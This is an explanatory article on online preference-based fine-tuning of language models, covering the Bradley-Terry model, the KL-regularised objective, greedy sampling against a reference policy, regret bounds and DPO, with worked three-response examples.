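# Online preference-based fine-tuning of language models by sampling from learned and reference policies

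## What is the training trying to achieve, and why collect preferences while it runs?

Online preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model to produce responses that people prefer. In each round, a judge (a person, or another model standing in for one) sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then updates a statistical model of the judge's preferences using this choice and all the earlier ones, and shifts the language model towards responses that the preference model rates highly. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. "Online" means that the judge keeps labelling responses while training runs.

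The two responses need not come from the same model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which the current model generates one response and a frozen copy of the initial model generates the other.

### Policies and comparisons

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response a is the text the model returns. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy, written π(a|x). The model builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

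The reference policy, π0, is the fixed model from which training starts. It has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, so its writing is fluent and mostly relevant. The learned policy starts as a copy of π0 and changes after each round of labels.

To improve the learned policy, the developer needs to know which responses are good. People give marks inconsistently, so a mark out of ten may be less useful than a choice between two responses, even though it seems to carry more information. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compared short video clips of game-playing agents and simulated robots much more consistently than they scored them. They also ran a test with simulated feedback, which removes human inconsistency. On the robot tasks, a model that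 learned from comparisons still did much better than one that learned from exact scores, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On the games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people labelling text also struggled to put consistent numbers on fine differences.

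Comparisons are noisy too. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports about 63% agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers who labeled the data, on choices between two responses. A preference label is therefore best treated as a random outcome whose probability depends on how good the two responses are.

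### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to write down those odds is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,a), a single number for its quality, and that response a beats response b with probability

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a win probability of 0.5, a reward difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way, and Bai and colleagues report that one unit of reward is worth about 174 Elo points.

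Only differences in reward enter the formula. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so no quantity of comparisons can pin down the absolute level. What comparisons can do is pick out the differences that best explain the labels. In a maximum likelihood fit, the developer chooses the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising

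−Σ log σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻)),

where a⁺ is the response that the judge preferred, a⁻ is the one the judge rejected, and the sum runs over all labels so far.

The assumption is convenient but not quite right. It implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap in quality is large, whereas real people sometimes press the wrong button whatever the gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten was chosen at random. The model also can't represent cycles, where a tends to beat b, b tends to beat c and c tends to beat a. A general preference model allows cycles because it gives each pair a win probability without assuming an underlying reward.

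### The objective

With a reward in hand, the obvious aim would be the policy with the highest expected reward. Developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The result is the KL-regularised objective:

J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x))].

The first average is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The second is over prompts, and it contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

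KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a|x) log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)), summed over all responses a.

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to preserve some variety in the responses and to keep the policy where the fitted reward is still valid, since a reward model trained only on ordinary responses may score strange ones very inaccurately. In some of their tasks the penalty was also part of the definition of success, because they asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

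This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, J is the sum over responses of

π(a|x) · [r(x,a) − β log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x))].

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π0(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) over all responses, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

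r(x,a) = β log(π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

Put this in place of r(x,a) in the sum. The terms in π0 cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the one best policy, and any other policy has a lower objective value, by β times its KL divergence from π*.

The best policy multiplies the probability of each response under the reference policy π0 by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and π0 gives the better one 10% of the time. If the better response's reward is higher by 1, the best policy gives it about 11% of the time with β = 10, 23% with β = 1, and 99.96% with β = 0.1. Lowering β therefore lets the reward move the policy further from π0. A response that has zero probability under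 π0 also has zero probability under the best policy, whatever the value of β.

Whether β is small depends on the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β appears in the solution. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their fitted reward to have a variance of 1 and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Bai and colleagues went as low as 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. Since the divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, the penalty was typically less than 0.1 units of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on small β because only then can the learned policy depart far enough from the reference policy to produce something new.

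The policy π* is impractical to compute exactly from its formula because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Even for the 24-token continuations in Ziego's experiments, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10^112 responses. Training therefore has to approximate π*, either by reinforcement learning on a fitted reward or by methods such as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model.

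### Offline and online collection

All of this assumes the reward is known. In practice the developer has only an estimate of it, and the quality of that estimate depends on which responses the judge has compared.

In offline training, the judge labels a fixed set of comparisons before training begins. Typically both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. In online training, the learned policy supplies new responses as it changes, and the judge labels those as well. These new labels may arrive one at a time or in large batches, and the developer may keep training the same model or, as Bai and colleagues did, train a fresh one on all the data at each iteration.

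The argument for collecting preferences during training is that a fixed dataset contains little information about the responses the improved policy will produce. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 tries, and its reward is 5 units above that of every other response to the same prompt. With β = 0.5, the best policy under the formula above gives this response about 69% of the time. Yet a dataset of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy on that prompt, or 2,000 responses, has an 82% chance of not containing it. The fitted model's reward for it is then an extrapolation from other responses. Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates, because training raises the probability of any response that the fitted model overrates. Offline data provides no later labels to correct this mistake, whereas in online training the policy soon samples the overrated response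 and the judge prefers the alternative.

Researchers use the term coverage for how well the responses that a sampler produces represent those that the target policy would produce. If μ(a|x) is the distribution from which the labelled responses come, a simple measure is the largest ratio

C = max π*(a|x)/μ(a|x), taken over all prompts and responses.

A value of 1 means that the sampler matches the target. In the example of the rare response, C is about 6,900. Some papers define C with an average instead of a maximum, but a large value always means that the sampler rarely produces something that the target policy produces often. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), methods that sample from a fixed reference policy have an error of order √(C/n) after n labels. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels, and a larger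 C increases the number of labels needed to reach any given error. An online learner can change μ. Once the first labels have moved the policy slightly towards π*, its next responses represent π* better, and C falls.

This works only if the early labels move the policy toward good responses, and they may not if those responses are too rare and too different from the common ones.

### Regret and sample complexity

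Theorists compare such methods by two measures, both based on the gap J(π*) − J(π), which is how far a policy π falls short of the best achievable value of the objective. A policy is ε-optimal if its gap is at most ε.

Sample complexity is the number of labels that a method needs before it can guarantee, with high probability, an ε-optimal policy. It suits a developer who cares only about the final model. Regret adds up the gaps along the way. If π_t is the learned policy in round t, then after T rounds

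Regret(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)], summed from t = 1 to T.

Regret is a suitable measure when people are already using the model while it learns, because every poor policy gives them worse responses. This definition counts only the learned policy. When the other response in each pair comes from the reference policy, half of the responses the judge reads do not count toward the regret.

How fast regret grows with T matters more than its size at any moment. A method that never improved would have regret proportional to T. If regret grows like √T, the average gap per round shrinks like 1/√T, and reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. If regret grows only like log T, the number is close to 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, these are roughly 10,000 and 100 labels, ignoring constants, which can be very large. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives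 general conditions for converting between regret bounds and bounds on the number of labels needed.

### Early work

Collecting preferences during training is older than most of this theory. Christiano and colleagues had an agent act and learn while people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and a reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots; with 5,500 labels, results on Atari games were mixed. When the team gathered all the labels at the start instead, performance was poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and added the KL penalty. Their online runs refitted the reward model 19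 times during training, mostly on responses from the current policy, but some comparisons included two responses from the learned policy and two from the reference policy. For continuing a story in a given style, online and offline labels did equally well. For summaries, with 60,000 labels either way, human evaluators preferred the online model on 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction puts the second figure at 71%). These numbers warrant some caution because training runs varied a good deal and labellers seem to have rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences. The online system was hard to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time the team noticed a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches.

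Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, did roughly that with models of 52 billion parameters. Their preference models had become unreliable at high scores. When they trained two preference models on separate halves of the data and optimised a policy against one, the two models' scores agreed at first, but later the one used for optimisation produced higher scores than the other. They attributed this to a shortage of examples of very good responses, so they had crowdworkers converse with the best current policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained both the preference models and the policies. They repeated this about once a week for some five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness, on top of 96,000 from earlier stages. Because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's responses, they deployed several versions at once. Crowdworkers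 clearly preferred the resulting models, but these had trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison. One policy used 44,000 comparisons from the original model. The other used the same number in equal parts from the original model, from the online policies, and from a procedure that generates several responses (most often 16) and keeps the one that a preference model scores highest. Crowdworkers preferred the policy with the mixed data. That is good evidence that responses from improved models make better training data, but only a third of the mixture came from the online policies, so the experiment cannot separate their contribution from that of the best-of-16 responses.

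## What happens in one round of the loop?

The loop that Wu and colleagues analyse is simpler than the systems Ziegler's and Bai's teams built. Each round, it collects one label, refits the reward, and moves directly to the best policy for the refitted reward.

1. Draw a prompt x_t from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. Draw one response, a_t, from the learned policy π_t, and another, b_t, from π0.
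3. Ask the judge which is better. Record y_t = 1 if the judge prefers a_t and y_t = 0 if the judge prefers b_t.
4. Fit a reward function R_t by maximum likelihood to all t labels collected so far.
5. Set the next learned policy to the exact optimum for that fit: π_{t+1}(a|x) = π0(a|x) · exp(R_t(x,a)/β) / Z_t(x), where Z_t(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Theorists call the last step greedy because it treats the fitted reward as if it were the true one. Earlier algorithms with guarantees of this kind were more complex. Some added a bonus to the reward of uncertain responses. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sampled the second response from an "enhancer", a policy designed to help the first policy learn. Wu and colleagues use neither method and prove that regret still grows only like log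 T. They also give a version that fits win probabilities directly, without deriving them from a reward.

### Three responses and a first label

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 0.5. The reference policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the best response is the rarest.

The reweighting formula gives weights of 0.6 · e⁰ = 0.600 for A, 0.3 · e¹ = 0.815 for B and 0.1 · e² = 0.739 for C. They sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives π* = (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). The objective at this optimum is β log Z = 0.384. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its objective is its expected reward, 0.25. Starting from the reference policy, the loop can therefore raise the objective by at most 0.134.

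In the first round the learned policy is still π0, so both responses come from it. Say they are A and B, and the judge prefers B, which happens 62% of the time. This label becomes more probable as B's fitted reward rises further above A's, so without a limit on the rewards, the maximum likelihood fit would make the gap infinite. Wu and colleagues restrict all rewards to the range from 0 to 1, so the fit puts A at 0 and B at 1. Any value for C fits equally well. If the fit happens to put C at 0, the next policy is (0.21, 0.76, 0.03), whose true objective of 0.19 is worse than π0's, even though the label was truthful.

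### Fitting the reward

Write Δ_i(R) = R(x_i,a_i) − R(x_i,b_i) for the reward gap that a candidate reward function R assigns to the pair in round i. The log-likelihood of all the labels is

L(R) = Σ [ y_i log σ(Δ_i(R)) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−Δ_i(R)) ], summed from i = 1 to t.

Only one of the two terms is active for each label, depending on who won. To find the maximum, differentiate. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and that of log σ(−z) is −σ(z). So the derivative of one label's contribution with respect to its gap Δ_i is

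y_i(1 − σ(Δ_i)) − (1 − y_i)σ(Δ_i) = y_i − σ(Δ_i).

If R has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, the chain rule gives the full gradient:

∇L = Σ (y_i − σ(Δ_i)) · (∇R(x_i,a_i) − ∇R(x_i,b_i)).

The first factor is the observed result (1 if a_i won, 0 if it lost) minus the probability of a win under the current fit. If the fit gave a_i a 90% chance and a_i won, the factor is 0.1, and the label raises the reward gap only slightly. If a_i lost, the factor is −0.9, and the label lowers the gap much more strongly. The second factor turns this into a change in the parameters that raises the reward of one response and lowers that of the other.

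In the example, each response has its own parameter, so the derivative of L with respect to R(C) is the number of comparisons that C won minus the number of wins the fit predicts for it. At the maximum, these two numbers are equal for every response, unless the limits on the rewards prevent this.

Suppose 65 rounds have gone by, and in 26 of them the two draws were the same response. In the other rounds, A was compared with B 29 times and B won 20, A with C five times and C won three, and B with C five times and C won two. With R(A) fixed at 0, the maximum likelihood fit is R(B) = 0.8 and R(C) = 0.4. This fit gives C a 59.9% chance against A and 40.1% against B, so C's expected wins in its ten comparisons are 5.0, and it won five. B's expected wins are 29 × 0.690 + 5 × 0.599 = 23.0, and it won 23. Because the log-likelihood is concave in these rewards, this match between expected and actual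 wins means that no other values of R(B) and R(C) do better.

This fit wrongly ranks B above C. The judge prefers C to B 62% of the time, but C won only two of the five comparisons. C would win two or fewer about 28% of the time. If C had won three, the fit would have been (0, 0.73, 0.78), which has the right order. Changing that one label out of 65 almost doubles C's fitted reward because so few of the labels involve C.

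### What the labels can determine

Holding A's reward at 0 was a convention, since comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. The rewards (5, 5.8, 5.4) fit the 65 labels just as well as (0, 0.8, 0.4). Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that with many prompts, the shift can be different for each one. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether the responses to one prompt are better than those to another.

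The policy needs nothing more. If c(x) is the shift, each response's weight becomes

π0(a|x) · exp((R(x,a) + c(x))/β) = exp(c(x)/β) · π0(a|x) · exp(R(x,a)/β).

The extra factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it also multiplies Z(x) and cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. The objective goes up by the average of c(x), the same amount for every policy. In the example, the value 0.384 depends on putting A at 0, but the gap of 0.134 between π* and π0 doesn't.

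Wu and colleagues use this freedom in their proof by subtracting from the fitted reward its average error over responses from π0. The remaining error on each response is relative to a typical reference response, and comparing the response with a draw from π0 gives direct information about that error. This is one reason it makes sense to pair the learned policy with the reference policy.

Other methods have to fix the overall level of the reward. Mei and colleagues encourage exploration by adding to the likelihood a term proportional to the best objective value attainable under the fitted reward. The fit could raise this term just by adding a constant to every reward, so they require the average reward under some fixed distribution of responses to be zero. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards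 that are linear in known features. They limit the size of the parameters and require them to sum to zero.

Comparisons of C with B and of B with A also give indirect evidence about the difference in reward between C and A, even if C and A are never compared with each other. But if a response is never compared with a different one, the data provide no information about its reward, unless the model ties that reward to those of other responses, as a neural network does.

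### How the next labels correct the policy

The fitted rewards (0, 0.8, 0.4) give weights of 0.6 · e⁰ = 0.600, 0.3 · e^1.6 = 1.486 and 0.1 · e^0.8 = 0.223, which sum to 2.308. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the new policy, (0.26, 0.64, 0.10). Its expected true reward is 0.418 and its KL penalty is 0.135, so its objective is 0.283. After 65 rounds, the loop has achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. B's probability has more than doubled, while C, the best response, is still at about 10%.

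The next round draws one response from this policy and one from π0. The chance of each pair is the product of the two responses' probabilities. For instance, the chance of drawing B from the learned policy and A from π0 is 0.64 × 0.6, or 39%. The reverse, A from the learned policy and B from π0, adds another 8%.

| Pair | Chance in the next round | Win probability under the fit | True win probability |
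|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 46.4% | 69.0% for B | 62.2% for B |
| C against B | 9.3% | 40.1% for C | 62.2% for C |
| C against A | 8.4% | 59.9% for C | 73.1% for C |
| Same response twice | 35.9% | 50% | 50% |

More than a third of the labels in the toy example contribute nothing to the gradient, because both draws are the same response and the two gradient terms cancel whatever the label. Long responses from a real language model rarely repeat word for word, so this problem is mostly limited to the toy example.

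C is paired with a different response in about 18% of rounds. The rate would be the same if both responses came from π0, so at this point the online loop samples C no more often than offline collection would, though it gains an advantage later.

The error on C appears as a difference between the last two columns. Against B, the fit predicts that C wins 40% of the time, but C actually wins 62%, so these labels pull C's reward up with an average force of 0.22. Against A, the average force is 0.13. When each pair is weighted by its chance of coming up, the next label on average pulls C up by 0.032, B down by 0.052 and A up by 0.020. These pulls are small, but the pulls of the 65 earlier labels cancel exactly at the current fit, so they initially don't resist the new label's pull.

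A single label can move the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the next round draws B from the learned policy and C from π0. If C wins, the refitted rewards are (0, 0.76, 0.60), and the policy's probability for C rises from 9.6% to 14.5%. If C loses, the rewards are (0, 0.83, 0.26), and the probability falls to 7.2%. C wins with probability 62%, so its probability under the policy tends to rise over many rounds.

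If we keep the policy fixed for another 200 rounds and the labels occur in their true proportions, a fit to all 265 labels gives about (0, 0.57, 0.86), with C highest. The corresponding policy is (0.287, 0.445, 0.268), and its objective is 0.376, only 0.007 below the optimum.

In the actual loop, the policy changes. As C's fitted reward rises, the learned policy produces C more often, so more of the labels involve C. Once the policy is close to π*, 37% of rounds compare C with a different response, twice the rate under π0 alone.

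The reference policy matters most when the fit is badly wrong. After the unlucky first label above, the learned policy gave C only 3% of the time. C would still be compared with a different response in 13% of the following rounds, and π0 would have supplied C in three quarters of those cases. However rarely the learned policy produces C, π0 still produces it one time in ten. This would help little if π0 produced C only one time in 10,000.

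### How accurate is the fit?

The standard guarantee concerns the fitted reward gaps, since the absolute level is out of reach. It rests on three assumptions. The true reward function R* is one of N candidates that the fit can choose from. Given its prompt and pair, each label is a fresh draw with the Bradley-Terry probability, independent of the earlier labels. And no candidate, including R*, ever puts two responses to the same prompt more than B apart. The pairs themselves may depend on earlier labels, as they must in this loop, because the learned policy does. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

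Σ [Δ_i(R_t) − Δ_i(R*)]² ≤ 2 · (2 + e^B + e^(−B))² · log(N/δ), summed from i = 1 to t.

The proof first bounds the error in win probabilities and then converts it into an error in rewards. For a candidate R and a single label, it divides the probability that R gives to the observed outcome by the true probability and takes the square root. Averaged over the judge's randomness, the result is 1 − H²/2, where H is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A candidate with wrong predictions therefore loses likelihood relative to R*, on average, with every label. Multiplying over all the labels and allowing for all N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate at least as likely as R* has values of H² that sum to at most 2 log(N/δ). This includes the maximum likelihood fit, since R* was among the candidates. H² is never smaller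 than the squared error in the win probability, so those squared errors also sum to at most 2 log(N/δ).

The conversion into rewards produces the large constant. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Its slope at a gap of B is 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), and the bound divides by the square of this slope. The factor in front of log(N/δ) is about 52 for B = 1, 980 for B = 3, and about 45,000 for B = 5.

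(Wu and colleagues print a factor of 2e, about 5.4, for B = 1. Their proof applies the slope once where the squared error needs it twice, and it also loses a factor of 2. The corrected factor is nearly ten times as large, but the way the bound depends on N and δ stays the same.)

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this growth is a real weakness of such algorithms, not just a result of loose analysis. When two responses are 5 units apart, the better one wins 99.3% of the time. An error of 0.001 in that probability corresponds to an error of about 0.15 in the reward gap, compared with only 0.004 for two equally good responses. They especially object to drawing the second response from the reference policy. If that policy is weak, the learned policy's response wins almost every time, whether or not it is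 the best one available, so the label provides little information. This objection matters little in the three-response example, because no gap exceeds 1 and even C beats A only 73% of the time. It matters much more for a prompt with a single correct answer that π0 rarely produces.

Even at B = 1 the bound is far from tight. Suppose the candidates fix A at 0 and set B and C to any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1, so that N = 121. With δ = 0.05, the bound allows the squared errors to sum to 403, while the actual sum after 65 rounds is 8.5. Only 39 of those rounds had two different responses, and no error could exceed 2, so the sum could not have passed 156 and the bound does not yet constrain it. The bound becomes useful over more rounds because its right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of labels. The average squared error over t rounds is therefore at most 403/t, which falls below 0.01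 after about 40,000 rounds. A guarantee that covers every round up to T at once replaces log(N/δ) with log(NT/δ), which adds little.

A second limitation, which matters more for the policy, is that the sum includes only pairs the loop has drawn. In the example, the fit puts C 0.4 below B when it should be 0.5 above, an error of 0.9. Only five of the 65 rounds compared B and C, so this serious error adds just 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 to the sum. For a pair compared n times, the bound limits the squared error to 403/n. With five comparisons that limit is 80.6, which is too large to be useful.

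Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound for linear rewards, with the number of features d in place of log N. After n labels, the typical error of the fitted gaps, averaged over the pairs in the data, is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). They also show that a small average error does not guarantee a good policy when the data is fixed in advance. In some of their cases, a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best achievable reward on average, however many labels are collected. That policy has no KL penalty to keep it near the responses in the data, and no later round in which the judge could see its mistakes.

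## How is a round carried out on a real language model?

Developers cannot compute the maximum likelihood fit or the optimal policy exactly for a real language model, because the reward function and the policy are neural networks with billions of parameters, so they approximate both by gradient descent. They either train a reward model and then improve the policy against it, or use DPO, which does both at once.

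### Training against a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model by gradient descent to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels, also called the logistic loss. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model, going through the comparisons once in batches of 512.

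Next comes the policy. Write π_θ for a policy with parameters θ. The gradient of the KL-regularised objective, with the fitted reward R in place of the true one, is

∇J(θ) = E[ (R(x,a) − β log(π_θ(a|x)/π0(a|x))) · ∇ log π_θ(a|x) ],

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π_θ. (Differentiating the logarithm inside the brackets adds another term, −β · E[∇ log π_θ(a|x)], but this is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.) The expression in brackets is the fitted reward minus a penalty that grows as the response becomes more probable than it was under π0. Call it the penalised reward, R̃.

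REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, estimates the average from m sampled responses and takes a step of size α:

θ ← θ + α · (1/m) Σ (R̃(x_i,a_i) − b(x_i)) · ∇ log π_θ(a_i|x_i).

The baseline b(x) estimates the average penalised reward for the prompt. Subtracting it from each response's reward makes the update less noisy without changing the update's expected value. The update makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method in early RLHF, trains a second network to predict the baseline. It also takes several steps on each batch, weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and clips that ratio to a narrow range around 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and uses the average reward of several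 responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

In the three-response example, the fitted rewards after 65 labels were (0, 0.8, 0.4), and the exact optimum gave B a probability of 64%. If each response has its own adjustable log-weight, one step of size 1 from π0 raises B's probability only from 30% to 37%, even with the average computed exactly. Further steps bring the policy closer to the optimum, where R̃ equals 0.42 for all three responses, so no response is better than the baseline and the gradient is zero.

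Real training is approximate in several ways. Each step averages over hundreds of sampled responses rather than all possible ones. Training stops after a limited number of steps, so the policy ends up between its starting point and the optimum. The network may be unable to represent the optimum, because the same parameters determine its responses to every prompt. PPO's clipping also distorts the gradient. Dong and colleagues add that PPO requires extensive tuning and must keep four large models in memory: the policy, the baseline network, the reward model and the reference policy.

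### Fitting the policy directly

DPO starts from the rearranged formula for the best policy. For any reward function R with optimal policy π_R,

R(x,a) = β log(π_R(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, which is all that a label depends on, the term β log Z(x) cancels:

R(x,a⁺) − R(x,a⁻) = β log(π_R(a⁺|x)/π0(a⁺|x)) − β log(π_R(a⁻|x)/π0(a⁻|x)).

Putting the right-hand side into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

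L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log(π(a⁺|x)/π0(a⁺|x)) − β log(π(a⁻|x)/π0(a⁻|x)) ).

This is the same maximum likelihood fit as before, with policies as the candidates. Each reward function has exactly one optimal policy. Conversely, any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as π0 is optimal for the reward β log(π/π0). It is also optimal for any reward that differs from this one by a constant for each prompt, and all of those rewards fit the labels equally well. So the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the optimal policy for the maximum likelihood reward. In the example, the policy (0.26, 0.64, 0.10) implies a reward gap between B and A of 0.5 · [log(0.64/0.30) − log(0.26/0.60)], or 0.8, the same as in the direct fit.

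The equivalence requires that the policy network can represent the optimal policy for every candidate reward and that training finds the true minimum, and neither condition holds exactly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Standard DPO also lacks the limit that Wu and colleagues put on rewards, so if a pair appears once in the data, its loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Instead of such a limit, practitioners rely on small learning rates and short training.

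A further problem is that the loss depends only on a difference between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, saw a model's mathematical reasoning collapse within a few steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁷, together with fresh responses from the current policy, prevented this. They attribute the collapse to a factor of 1/π(a⁻|x) in the gradient, which becomes very large once the rejected response a⁻ is rare, so training does little except make that response even less likely. With fresh responses, both the preferred and the rejected one start with a reasonable probability.

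Xiong and colleagues also found that the derivation does not always hold when part of the text comes from outside the policy, as it does when their models write code, read the output and continue. The unwanted terms still cancel if the earlier text fully determines the output, as it does for most code. If the outside text is random, such as a person's replies, an extra term remains and the usual loss no longer leads to the best policy.

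### Online and iterative DPO

The DPO loss works on any set of labelled pairs, including a fixed one, but online DPO produces new pairs throughout training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual steps: sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, score them with a reward model, treat the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, take a DPO step, and repeat. This procedure needs a reward model, which offline DPO doesn't, but it doesn't need a baseline network.

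Iterative DPO does the same in long rounds. The developer generates responses to thousands of prompts, labels them all, and trains on them before generating more. In the version that *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes, each of T rounds typically uses a different 1/T of the prompts. A DPO-trained policy can act as the judge, since β log(π/π0) is itself a reward. Lanchantin and colleagues treat online and iterative DPO as points on one scale. After every s updates, they copy the trained weights to the model that generates responses. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when s = ∞.

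Unlike in the theoretical loop, the judge in these procedures is often a reward model that developers trained beforehand on human comparisons and then left unchanged. New labels therefore add only the fixed model's scores for new responses, not new human judgements. The labels are also deterministic if the response with the higher score always wins, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a response that is 1 unit better still loses 27% of the time. If the same pair came up repeatedly, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap between their rewards would be infinite, whatever the actual difference in scores. The policy then learns which response scored higher but not reliably by how much, and how strongly the policy changes depends on when training stops.

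The alternative is to keep refitting the reward model to human preferences, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes. This is closer to the theory, but people have to keep labelling.

### The two jobs of the reference policy

In the loop that Wu and colleagues analyse, the KL penalty in the objective measures distance from π0, and π0 also supplies one of the two responses in each comparison. Most practical recipes use π0 only in the KL penalty and draw both responses from the current policy or recent versions of it. For example, Xiong and colleagues drew 20 of every 30 responses from the current policy and 10 from the previous round's policy.

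Some recipes also change the anchor, resetting it to the latest policy at the start of each round. The exact update then becomes

π_{t+1}(a|x) ∝ π_t(a|x) · exp(R_t(x,a)/β),

where ∝ means equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Applying this T times from π0 gives a policy proportional to π0(a|x) · exp((R_1(x,a) + … + R_T(x,a))/β). If the fitted rewards have settled near some R, this is close to the optimum for R with a penalty weight of β/T. The penalty on the total distance from π0 thus gets weaker every round. In the limit the policy simply picks the response with the highest reward, and β affects only how fast it gets there.

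In the three-response example with the true rewards and β = 0.5, the best response, C, has a probability of 34% after one round. After three rounds with resets, its probability is 86%, and after ten it is more than 99.9%. The expected reward after three rounds is 0.92, compared with 0.53 at π*. But the original objective, which penalizes distance from π0, is then 0.08, lower than its value of 0.25 at π0. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer wants to stay near π0 or used the penalty only to keep training stable.

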